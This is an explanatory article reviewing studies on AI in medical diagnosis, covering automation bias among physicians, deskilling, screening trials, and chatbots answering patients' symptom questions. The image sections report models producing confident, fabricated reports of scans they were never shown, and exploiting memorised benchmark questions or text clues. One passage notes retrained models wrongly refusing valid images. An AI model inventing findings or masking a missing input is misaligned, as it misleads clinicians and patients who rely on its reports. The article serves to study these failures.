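In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues planted errors in ChatGPT's recommendations to test whether doctors in Pakistan would dismiss wrong advice. Doctors who could read the altered recommendations scored about 14 percentage points lower than doctors who could read the originals.

### A trial with planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training on what chatbots can do, how to question them and how to check their answers. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could use ordinary reference works and a recommendation from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned 22 physicians to a group with unmodified recommendations and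 22 to a group with deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. NEJM Clinician, which summarizes medical research for doctors, reports that about 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT.

The score covered reasoning as well as the final answer. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, their top diagnosis and up to three next steps. The AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave one point for each plausible diagnosis on the list and one or two points for the other answers, depending on how correct they were. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

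| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Score for the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the averages.

Reading a wrong recommendation probably did more damage than these averages suggest, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted errors and some physicians never looked at the advice. Suppose that the errors affected only those who read them, and that 70% of physicians read the recommendation in every case. The average loss for each wrong recommendation read would then be

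$$\frac{14}{0.5 \times 0.7} = 40 \text{ points}.$$

### Would a colleague's mistake have done the same?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information from any source, not a special tendency to trust machines. A wrong hint from a colleague or a textbook might have misled the physicians just as badly. Both groups received their advice from ChatGPT, so testing this objection would require another group that reads the same wrong text but believes a human specialist wrote it.

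In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues showed 265 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. Two of the suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but some physicians were told that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice sharply reduced accuracy in both groups, and the label made no significant difference. When the advice was wrong, 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians gave the wrong diagnosis both times. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from AI, but wrong advice still reduced their accuracy.

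These results support the objection, although a short diagnosis attached to an X-ray is less persuasive than a page of fluent argument from a chatbot. The label can also matter when all the advice is correct. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, physicians given only correct advice were more accurate when they thought it came from AI.

If Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what happened in Pakistan, but patients would be no safer. A chatbot can also repeat one mistake to thousands of doctors, whereas a colleague's mistake usually reaches few patients.

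The trial also had no group that worked without advice, so some of the 14 points may reflect how much correct advice helped the first group rather than how much wrong advice harmed the second. The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, makes this point about training.

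### Biased predictions and heat maps

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) avoided the first of these problems by measuring clinicians' accuracy without AI before showing them any predictions. Their 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each judged whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Each participant assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one.

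The biased models used shortcuts like those that some of the same researchers had earlier built into X-ray models. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the prediction. For the biased models, these were irrelevant areas, such as those showing low bone density.

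| Change from the unaided accuracy of 73.0% | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps reduced the harm by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have done nothing or prevented more than half of the loss. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious and expected clinicians to notice them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two-thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be biased by patients' demographics. They may not have understood what a heat map over the wrong part of an X-ray meant.

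The unaided baseline also makes it possible to estimate how often a model can be badly wrong before it does more harm than good. If a share $q$ of the predictions are as misleading as the biased ones, the average change in accuracy without heat maps is

$$2.9\,(1-q) - 11.3\,q,$$

which is zero when $q$ is about 0.20. Clinicians in this study would therefore have benefited overall if fewer than about one in five predictions had been biased, whereas the researchers had made it one in two. The estimate is rough, since people may become less watchful when errors are rare.

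Experience only partly protects doctors from wrong advice. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. AI can also mislead doctors by failing to flag a cancer. In another study, ten British screening readers working alone found a median of 71% of a group of cancers that an AI system had missed, but only 39% when they used the system. Both experiments contained far more errors than readers would meet in practice.

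### Confidence signals and the order of advice

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to make physicians more careful. In the study, 72 AI-trained physicians worked on six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

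These physicians could have scored higher without thinking more critically, because a red light beside a wrong recommendation is a strong hint and they could simply trust the light instead of the chatbot. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to detect. When a chatbot makes a mistake by itself, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and the light could then be green. Because all the physicians in the second group saw both signals, the trial cannot show which signal helped.

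Cues about responsibility may also improve physicians' diagnoses. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu analysed 96 physicians' answers to ten cases. The physicians made a diagnosis, then saw one from GPT-5.2 and could change their own if the two differed. Those told that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of their final diagnoses right, almost the same as the control group's 59.2%. A third group, which received cues about responsibility when they and the model disagreed, got 71.7% right. With only 24 physicians in each group, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 21 points.

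Researchers quoted in Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* found that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. But showing the chatbot the doctor's diagnosis first can make its advice worse. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites an analysis of 58 sampled cases from a trial by Everett and colleagues. The model repeated every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. It is probably safest for doctors to write down their own diagnosis, ask the chatbot without revealing it, and then compare the two answers.

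It is less clear how much doctors rely on chatbots in ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial in which researchers could not reliably tell the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's help from those of doctors who had not. This is good evidence that the doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments, but it does not show what they did when the assessments were wrong.

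### Do doctors lose skills when they work with AI?

Even a doctor who uses good advice well may become worse at working without it, an effect called *deskilling*. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the video. Doctors who find adenomas in a larger share of their patients have fewer patients who later develop bowel cancer.

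Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced such a system. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

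However, the study had no comparison centres that never introduced AI, so a seasonal change or another trend could have caused some of the drop. The centres may also have tended to use AI for patients at higher risk, in which case doctors would have found fewer adenomas in the examinations without it even if their skill had not changed. Statistical adjustment corrects only for recorded differences between patients. If the doctors did search less thoroughly, they may have got into the habit of waiting for the AI's marks while still being able to find adenomas by themselves.

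A Norwegian trial tested what happens when the AI is taken away. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies and counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
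| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval includes a small loss but excludes one as large as the Polish estimate of 0.69. Both results may be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegian ones had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may wear off. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, which are easier to overlook.

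### Better screening and more accurate diagnoses

The strongest evidence that AI can improve doctors' work comes from MASAI, a trial of breast screening in Sweden. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez gives the results:

| | AI-supported reading | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
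| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload also fell by 44%. Radiologists who relied too much on the AI could have missed cancers it failed to mark, cancelling out these gains, but more cancers would then have appeared between screenings. Slightly fewer appeared, though the difference could be due to chance.

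The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Across both rows of cancers, doctors diagnosed 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the other. Some of the extra cancers would probably have caused trouble later, but others might never have. Finding harmless cancers raises sensitivity without helping anyone. MASAI did not measure this overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

AI systems can now diagnose difficult cases much better than general physicians. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that simulates a panel of medical experts and works through a case step by step, asking questions and ordering tests. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard simulated cases. Microsoft's figure for generalist physicians with access to reference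 materials was 36%. On emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

These physicians worked under fairer conditions than those in Microsoft's earlier test, from 2025. According to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, the physicians in Microsoft's test could not use search engines or textbooks or consult colleagues, and they scored 19.9% against the system's 85%. Both tests used simulated cases, so neither shows whether patients would have recovered more often. Microsoft plans a study in a hospital.

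A more accurate system does not automatically make its users more accurate. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 physicians had a median score of 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The physicians may have rejected correct advice (underreliance) or asked the wrong questions, but the trial did not measure which.

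### When following the system is the better policy

Overreliance is usually described as a mistake, but a doctor who always follows a good model can do better than one who tries to judge its advice. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of 1,000 cases that a doctor and a model diagnose separately. Both are right in 845 cases and both are wrong in 15. In 80 cases only the doctor is wrong, and in 60 only the model is. The result then depends on what the doctor does when they disagree:

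| The doctor's policy | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice accepted over a right diagnosis | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the first diagnosis | 80 | 0 | 905 |
| Follow the model in a random half of disagreements | 40 | 30 | 915 |
| Always follow the model | 0 | 60 | 925 |
| Accept 90% of the right advice and reject half of the wrong advice | 8 | 30 | 947 |

The third policy has the most overreliance, but it beats the first two. In general, let $A$ be the number of cases in which only the doctor is wrong and $B$ the number in which only the model is. If the doctor accepts a share $a$ of the right advice in the first set and rejects a share $b$ of the wrong advice in the second, judging each case is better than always following the model only when

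$$B\,b > A\,(1-a).$$

In terms of the reliance table, correct rejections must outnumber cases of underreliance.

On Microsoft's hard cases, physicians would find it difficult to improve on the system's diagnoses by overruling some of them. Out of every 100 cases, the system was wrong in 17 and the physicians were right in 36. Even if the physicians were right in all 17 cases that the system got wrong, the system alone would be right in 64. A physician who recognized every one of the system's errors would have to reject fewer than 17 of those 64 correct diagnoses, or about a quarter, to be right more often than the system. If the physicians' successes were unrelated to the system's, the physician would have to reject fewer than about 6 of 53.

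The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. A doctor might reasonably overrule a model that is usually right if following it could mean missing a heart attack and checking requires only a blood test. When it makes sense to overrule a model also differs for members of the public, who know less medicine, and for drivers supervising a car, who have less time to check.

The policy depends most on how accurate the model is for the patients being treated. In an editorial on Jabbour's study quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, Rohan Khera and colleagues note that deferring may benefit patients where a model performs well and harm them where it does not. Epic's sepsis alarm showed how much accuracy can vary between hospitals. Amoei and colleagues therefore propose that each hospital record its doctors' diagnoses before they see the model's, then compare both with the confirmed diagnosis. This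 would show how often each is wrong alone and how often both are wrong together. A published benchmark score can't show this, and it is a poor measure even of the model's ability if the model can answer the questions without the skill they are meant to test.

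## Chatbots that diagnose from medical images they were never shown

Most current chatbots are multimodal models, which take images as well as text. They may depend on shortcuts as the COVID-19 detectors did, even though companies train them on huge collections of writing and pictures, not on X-rays from two sources. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about medical and everyday images but attached no image. The models usually answered anyway, and on standard benchmarks they were often right.

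### Descriptions of images that did not exist

The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as which fracture a chest X-ray showed or what a licence plate said. They sent the questions without the images to GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and several related models. GPT-5 marked the replies. A reply counted as a *mirage* if it neither mentioned the missing image nor expressed any uncertainty.

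On average, the models produced mirages more than 60% of the time. For most of them, the rate rose to 90–100% when the prompt also told them to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in benchmark tests. With no image to look at, GPT-5 wrote a full report describing a normal chest X-ray, and Gemini 3 Pro reported a large stroke on a brain scan. Asked about the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

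The invented diagnoses leaned towards serious disease. Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times about each of five kinds of image it had not been shown: a chest X-ray, a brain scan, a heart tracing, a tissue slide and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases were more common overall, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this is because images tend to enter training collections when they show something noteworthy.

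Each of these requests falsely listed one attached image, so it resembled a failed upload. Models noticed a missing image more often in ordinary chat apps than through the companies' programming interfaces, but adding the false attachment count largely removed this advantage.

### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues also ran four models on six benchmarks, with and without the images. Without the images, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average, and the share was at the high end for the medical benchmarks.

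These percentages overstate what the models could do without images, because some correct answers are luck. On a yes-or-no benchmark, a model that scores 70% with images would keep 71% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. A fairer measure first subtracts the score expected from guessing. MicroVQA, a benchmark of microscope images, has five options per question, so guessing scores 20%. The paper's counts for this benchmark work out as follows:

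| Model | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Share of the advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 25% |

Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate of the three, depended on the images far more than the others. It gained 36.7 points from them, more than it scored without them. This contradicts the paper's statement that every model scored more without images than it gained from them.

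One proposed way to clean a benchmark is to remove every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this removed 77% of MicroVQA and 74% of MedXpertQA-MM, a medical benchmark that also has five options. Luck inflates these figures too, because if three models guessed independently at random among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions.

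### Clues, memorised questions and ignored images

Even after allowing for luck, the models scored much higher than they should have without images. There are three possible explanations. The wording of a question or its options may contain clues to the answer. A model may have memorised the question, because public benchmarks often end up in training data, which is a form of leakage. Or a model may ignore the image even when it has one. Clues and memorised questions make a benchmark too easy, but a model that ignores images could also harm a patient even when it is given the X-ray.

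The best evidence that models can rely on clues in the text comes from a small text-only model with 3 billion parameters. Asadi and colleagues trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On questions held back from training, it beat every multimodal model in the comparison and exceeded the radiologists' average by more than 10%. The underlying model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions. It must have found patterns in how the questions and answers were written. However, the radiologists had not practised on 100,000 questions in the same style. The result shows that a model can do well on this benchmark without seeing an X-ray, but not that larger models do well for the same reason.

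Without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the benchmark. The name contains no medical information, so the model had probably memorised something about the benchmark itself, either particular questions or the usual pattern of answers.

Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) examined these explanations more closely in *The Illusion of Readiness*, testing six models on image quizzes from two medical journals. When they removed the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and from 86.6% to 82.9% on those from *JAMA*. Many of these questions describe the patient's symptoms, so a good doctor could also answer some of them without the picture.

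The researchers therefore selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would score 20%. They then changed the options in several ways:

| Version of the 175 questions | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| Options in a new order | 32.0% | 70.9% |
| One wrong option replaced | 33.1% | 69.7% |
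| All four wrong options replaced | 20.0% | 90.9% |

Reordering the options lowered GPT-5's score by ten correct answers without the image and raised it by eight with the image. Gu and colleagues say the gain may be random variation. The loss could be too, so the reordering test is weak evidence.

A more informative test kept the correct option and replaced the wrong ones with options from other questions. With all four replaced, GPT-5 without the image did no better than guessing. It had therefore not simply favoured diagnoses that are often correct, since that would still have beaten guessing. It needed the original wrong options, which may have helped it recognise a question it had memorised, because many of the questions do little more than ask for the diagnosis. The original options may also have contained a clue, for example if the wrong ones were all variations on the right one. Only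 new, unpublished questions could distinguish between these two explanations.

Without the images, GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the original 175 questions because it usually refused to answer. Refusing is sensible when the image is missing, but a benchmark that counts only correct answers scores it lower than guessing.

### Swapping the image instead of removing it

None of these results shows that a model ignores an image it is given. To test for that, Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and they concluded that models rely on learned associations between images and answers.

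But the same numbers are good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. A model that ignored them would give the same answer to both versions of a question. Since the correct answers differ, its two scores could not add up to more than 100%. GPT-5's add up to 135%, so it was right on both versions of at least 35% of the questions. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read, which could explain part of the drop.

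In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues used a better-controlled image swap. They asked eight freely downloadable systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. For questions about whether an X-ray showed a particular finding, such as fluid around the lungs, they substituted another patient's X-ray. The correct answer stayed the same in one version and was reversed in the other. The table shows six of the systems. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a system that always gives the same answer scores 50%.

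| System | Accuracy on all questions | Balanced accuracy where the image is needed | Correct answers changed, same finding | Correct answers changed, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 63.4% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 61.0% | 26% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 57.4% | 24% | 54% |
| MedGemma-27B-text (no images) | 55.3% | 53.0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
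| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 48.9% | 14% | 15% |

Two multimodal models, LLaVA-Med and Mistral, scored below a medical model that received only the text. LLaVA-Med answered yes to every question, and Mistral changed its answers about as often when the image was swapped for one with the same finding as when it was swapped for one with the opposite finding. The other three multimodal models used the images and beat the text-only model on questions that required them. But they kept about half of their correct answers after a swap to the opposite finding had made those answers wrong.

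The study also explains why removing an image can mislead researchers. When the three models that used the films were given random noise or a photograph of a cat instead, they either declined to answer or answered "no" to every question about a finding. Their accuracy then depended only on how often "no" was correct for the questions they answered.

The mix of questions matters just as much in comparisons with doctors. On 200 films, half of which had the finding, two radiologists were right 86% and 82% of the time, while the systems were right 50% to 73% of the time. On another 80 films, all of which had the finding, LLaVA-Med scored 100% by always answering yes, while three radiologists scored 59% to 81%.

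A model can use an image and still keep its answer when part of the image is missing, because some evidence often remains outside that part. When the researchers covered the area that a radiologist had marked as showing the finding, the three models that used the films changed 21% to 28% of their correct answers, while one radiologist changed 13% and the other 38%.

### An old shortcut with a convincing description

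The cause is much the same as in the X-ray classifiers, but a chatbot can also find misleading cues in the question and skip the image altogether. Ahmed and colleagues calculate how much training penalises this. If $L_{\text{text}}$ is the lowest average penalty for a model that ignores the image and $L_{\text{best}}$ the lowest for one that can use it, then

$$L_{\text{text}} - L_{\text{best}} = H(A\mid Q) - H(A\mid Q,V).$$

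Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer $A$, given the question $Q$ alone or together with the image $V$. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the question gives no hint, ignoring the image leaves 1 bit of uncertainty per question. If the wording alone makes "yes" 95% likely, ignoring the image leaves only 0.29 bits, so training pushes the model much less towards using it. In ordinary training data, every question also comes with a matching image, so training doesn't teach the model to decline when the image is missing or mismatched.

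Unlike a COVID-19 classifier, which produced only a score without reasons, a chatbot fluently describes findings and their locations, as a radiologist's report would. Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between the descriptions models wrote with an image and those they wrote without one. A doctor therefore cannot tell from the text alone whether the model received the scan, and has to open the scan to check. Software may help, since *Mirage Probes* (2026) reports that researchers can detect from a model's internal activity when it is describing an image it was never shown.

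Another remedy is to include questions with blank or wrong images in training. Ahmed and colleagues further trained ten freely available models to answer questions paired with the right image and decline those paired with a blank or wrong one. Before this training, the models gave unsupported answers to 45% to 88% of the questions with blank or wrong images, and afterwards to 3% to 18%. Most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The models also began to refuse some valid images. In four training runs of one model, it refused between 3.5% and 25% of valid images, and the higher rate would make it hard to use in a clinic.

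### Newer models

Asadi, Gu and their colleagues tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer versions have not always done better. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test that removed the images from a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. GPT-5.1 still tried to answer 34% of the time, and GPT-5.2 89%. OpenAI found that strict instructions, such as to output only a whole number, caused part of the increase, because GPT-5.2 followed them instead of reporting the missing chart. With looser instructions, GPT-5.1 still tried to answer 34% of the time, and GPT-5.2 54%.

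Some models now decline to answer when the image is missing. Gemma-4-26B did so for every question about a finding in the study by Lotfinia and colleagues, whereas Qwen3-VL-32B still answered. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026 without images.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, does show how well those models read images they are given. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. More than half of the questions came with an image. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, while people working alone answered 91% of a subset correctly.

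Consistency was lower. The questions came in groups of four close variants, and the researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. The five best models averaged 86%. If each had made random errors on 3% of its tries, it would have got all 16 answers right only 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$), so the errors must cluster on particular questions. In most groups where the best models failed, they failed on only one of the four variants.

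Another AI model classified 73% of the wrong answers as mistakes of visual perception, such as misjudging a position or miscounting objects. In a further 8%, the tested model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of reading the question as written, which resembles a shortcut. On the groups of vision questions, GPT-6.2 Astra met the 16-answer standard 90% of the time and Claude Fable 5.2 62% of the time. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

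These error rates do not apply directly to medicine. The pictures were not medical scans, and Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the rates are higher than they would be for ordinary pictures. One result may still matter for scans. When the researchers reduced the amount of reasoning Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 on visual ones. If the same is true of medical images, letting a chatbot reason for longer will do little to correct its misreading of a scan.

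## Members of the public who ask a chatbot about their symptoms

People who fall ill at home usually have no scan to upload, so they describe their symptoms in words. ChatGPT receives more than 40 million healthcare questions a day, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. The answers can affect whether people see a doctor. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a survey by the health-policy organization KFF in which 41% of people who used AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

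### The Oxford trial

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 1,298 people chosen to represent UK adults. The researchers registered their plan in advance. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is always breathless and exhausted. Participants played the patient, named conditions that could explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

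Chance decided whether a participant used GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* report the results from the 2025 preprint:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
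|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | at most 34.5% | about 44% |
| Control group | 47.0% | no worse than with a chatbot |

People given a chatbot named a relevant condition at least 12.5 percentage points less often than people without one. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, the chatbots probably caused the difference, perhaps by replacing a web search that would have worked better. The chatbots also gave people no advantage in choosing what action to take, which matters more to a patient's safety. Better communication alone would not have fixed this, since the models on their own chose the right action only 56% of the time on average.

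### Where the right diagnosis was lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when it received the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. At most 34.5% of the participants' final answers included a relevant condition. About half of the drop therefore occurred before GPT-4o made its suggestions and half afterwards.

The first half came largely from missing details. One participant with a gallstones scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway meal but did not say where the pain was. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer. Wording also affected the advice. Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage scenario to GPT-4o, and both mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o advised getting medical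 help immediately. The other described a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested a possible migraine and rest in a dark room.

The first message included a fact that the second didn't, although Science News presents the difference as a small change in wording with a large effect. The fact was that the headache started suddenly, which doctors treat as a warning sign of bleeding. A good doctor who heard only the second description would have asked how the headache began.

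The second half of the loss came mostly from participants relying too little on the model. In at least 31% of the GPT-4o conversations (65.7% minus 34.5%), the model suggested a relevant condition that the participant left out of the final answer. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, also reports that the right diagnosis often came up during a conversation but the person was no longer considering it by the end.

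The models offered an average of 2.2 possible diagnoses, of which participants kept about 1.33. Suppose that one suggestion was right in each of the 65.7% of conversations with a relevant condition, and that participants chose at random which suggestions to keep. The share of final answers with a relevant condition would then have been about

$$0.657 \times \frac{1.33}{2.2} \approx 0.40.$$

The actual share was lower. The comparison is rough because it combines averages from different models and conversations, but it suggests that participants could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. The participant who accepted indigestion relied on the chatbot too much, while those who dropped a correct diagnosis relied on it too little, so telling people to trust chatbots less would help in some conversations and do harm in others. Unlike these participants, the physicians in Pakistan who read planted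 errors had the medical training to judge what they read.

### Missing details as dataset shift

Medical benchmarks use questions that an expert has put in order, with the relevant facts included, while people at home describe their symptoms in fragments. This is a dataset shift between the test and real use. It affects the inputs, since the illnesses and the medical facts stay the same. It is less clearly a shift from the training data, because chatbots train on a lot of ordinary writing, including vague questions about health.

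An incomplete message also limits how accurate any model can be. In an invented example, 100 people write only that their stomach hurts after rich food, and 80 of them have indigestion while 20 have gallstones. A model that answers at once does best by always suggesting indigestion, which is right for 80 people but wrong for everyone with gallstones. Now suppose that the pain is under the right ribs in 90% of the people with gallstones and 10% of those with indigestion. A model that asks where the pain is, and suggests gallstones only when it is under the right ribs, will be right for 90 people, including 18 of the 20 with gallstones.

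Unlike the sepsis alarm and the weather model, a chatbot can ask for missing information. In the trial, however, participants had to know what to tell it.

The trial also differed from real use. The participants were not ill and worked from a written description, whereas patients can feel where it hurts but may not know which facts are relevant. The Decoder reports that the researchers used the models through programming interfaces, without the instructions that companies give their chat apps, and did not test models that reason step by step before answering.

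### Simulated patients and newer models

Testing chatbots on people is slow, so developers often have another language model play the patient. The Oxford team tried this, telling the model to use everyday language, keep its messages short and not draw on medical knowledge. With these simulated patients, 60.7% of answers included a relevant condition. That result would have led a developer to expect people using chatbots to beat the control group's 47.0%, but real people using them did worse than the control group. Simple language was probably not enough to make the simulated patients realistic, since a model can still pass on the details that matter and pick out a correct diagnosis.

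*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested whether a chatbot diagnoses more accurately when it leads the conversation. The researchers randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users, who described their own symptoms, to five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead. The other four gathered more information before giving their final list of possible diagnoses, and their accuracy was on average about 28% higher. Two of these four asked standard questions from medical training, and in 77.5% of cases their lists of five included the diagnosis a clinician later gave. The two that chose their own questions reached 72.1%, which was not significantly different.

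This is good evidence that questions can recover much of what users leave out. However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of five diagnoses, so the study does not show whether users would have picked the right one. The study also relies on the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a clinician.

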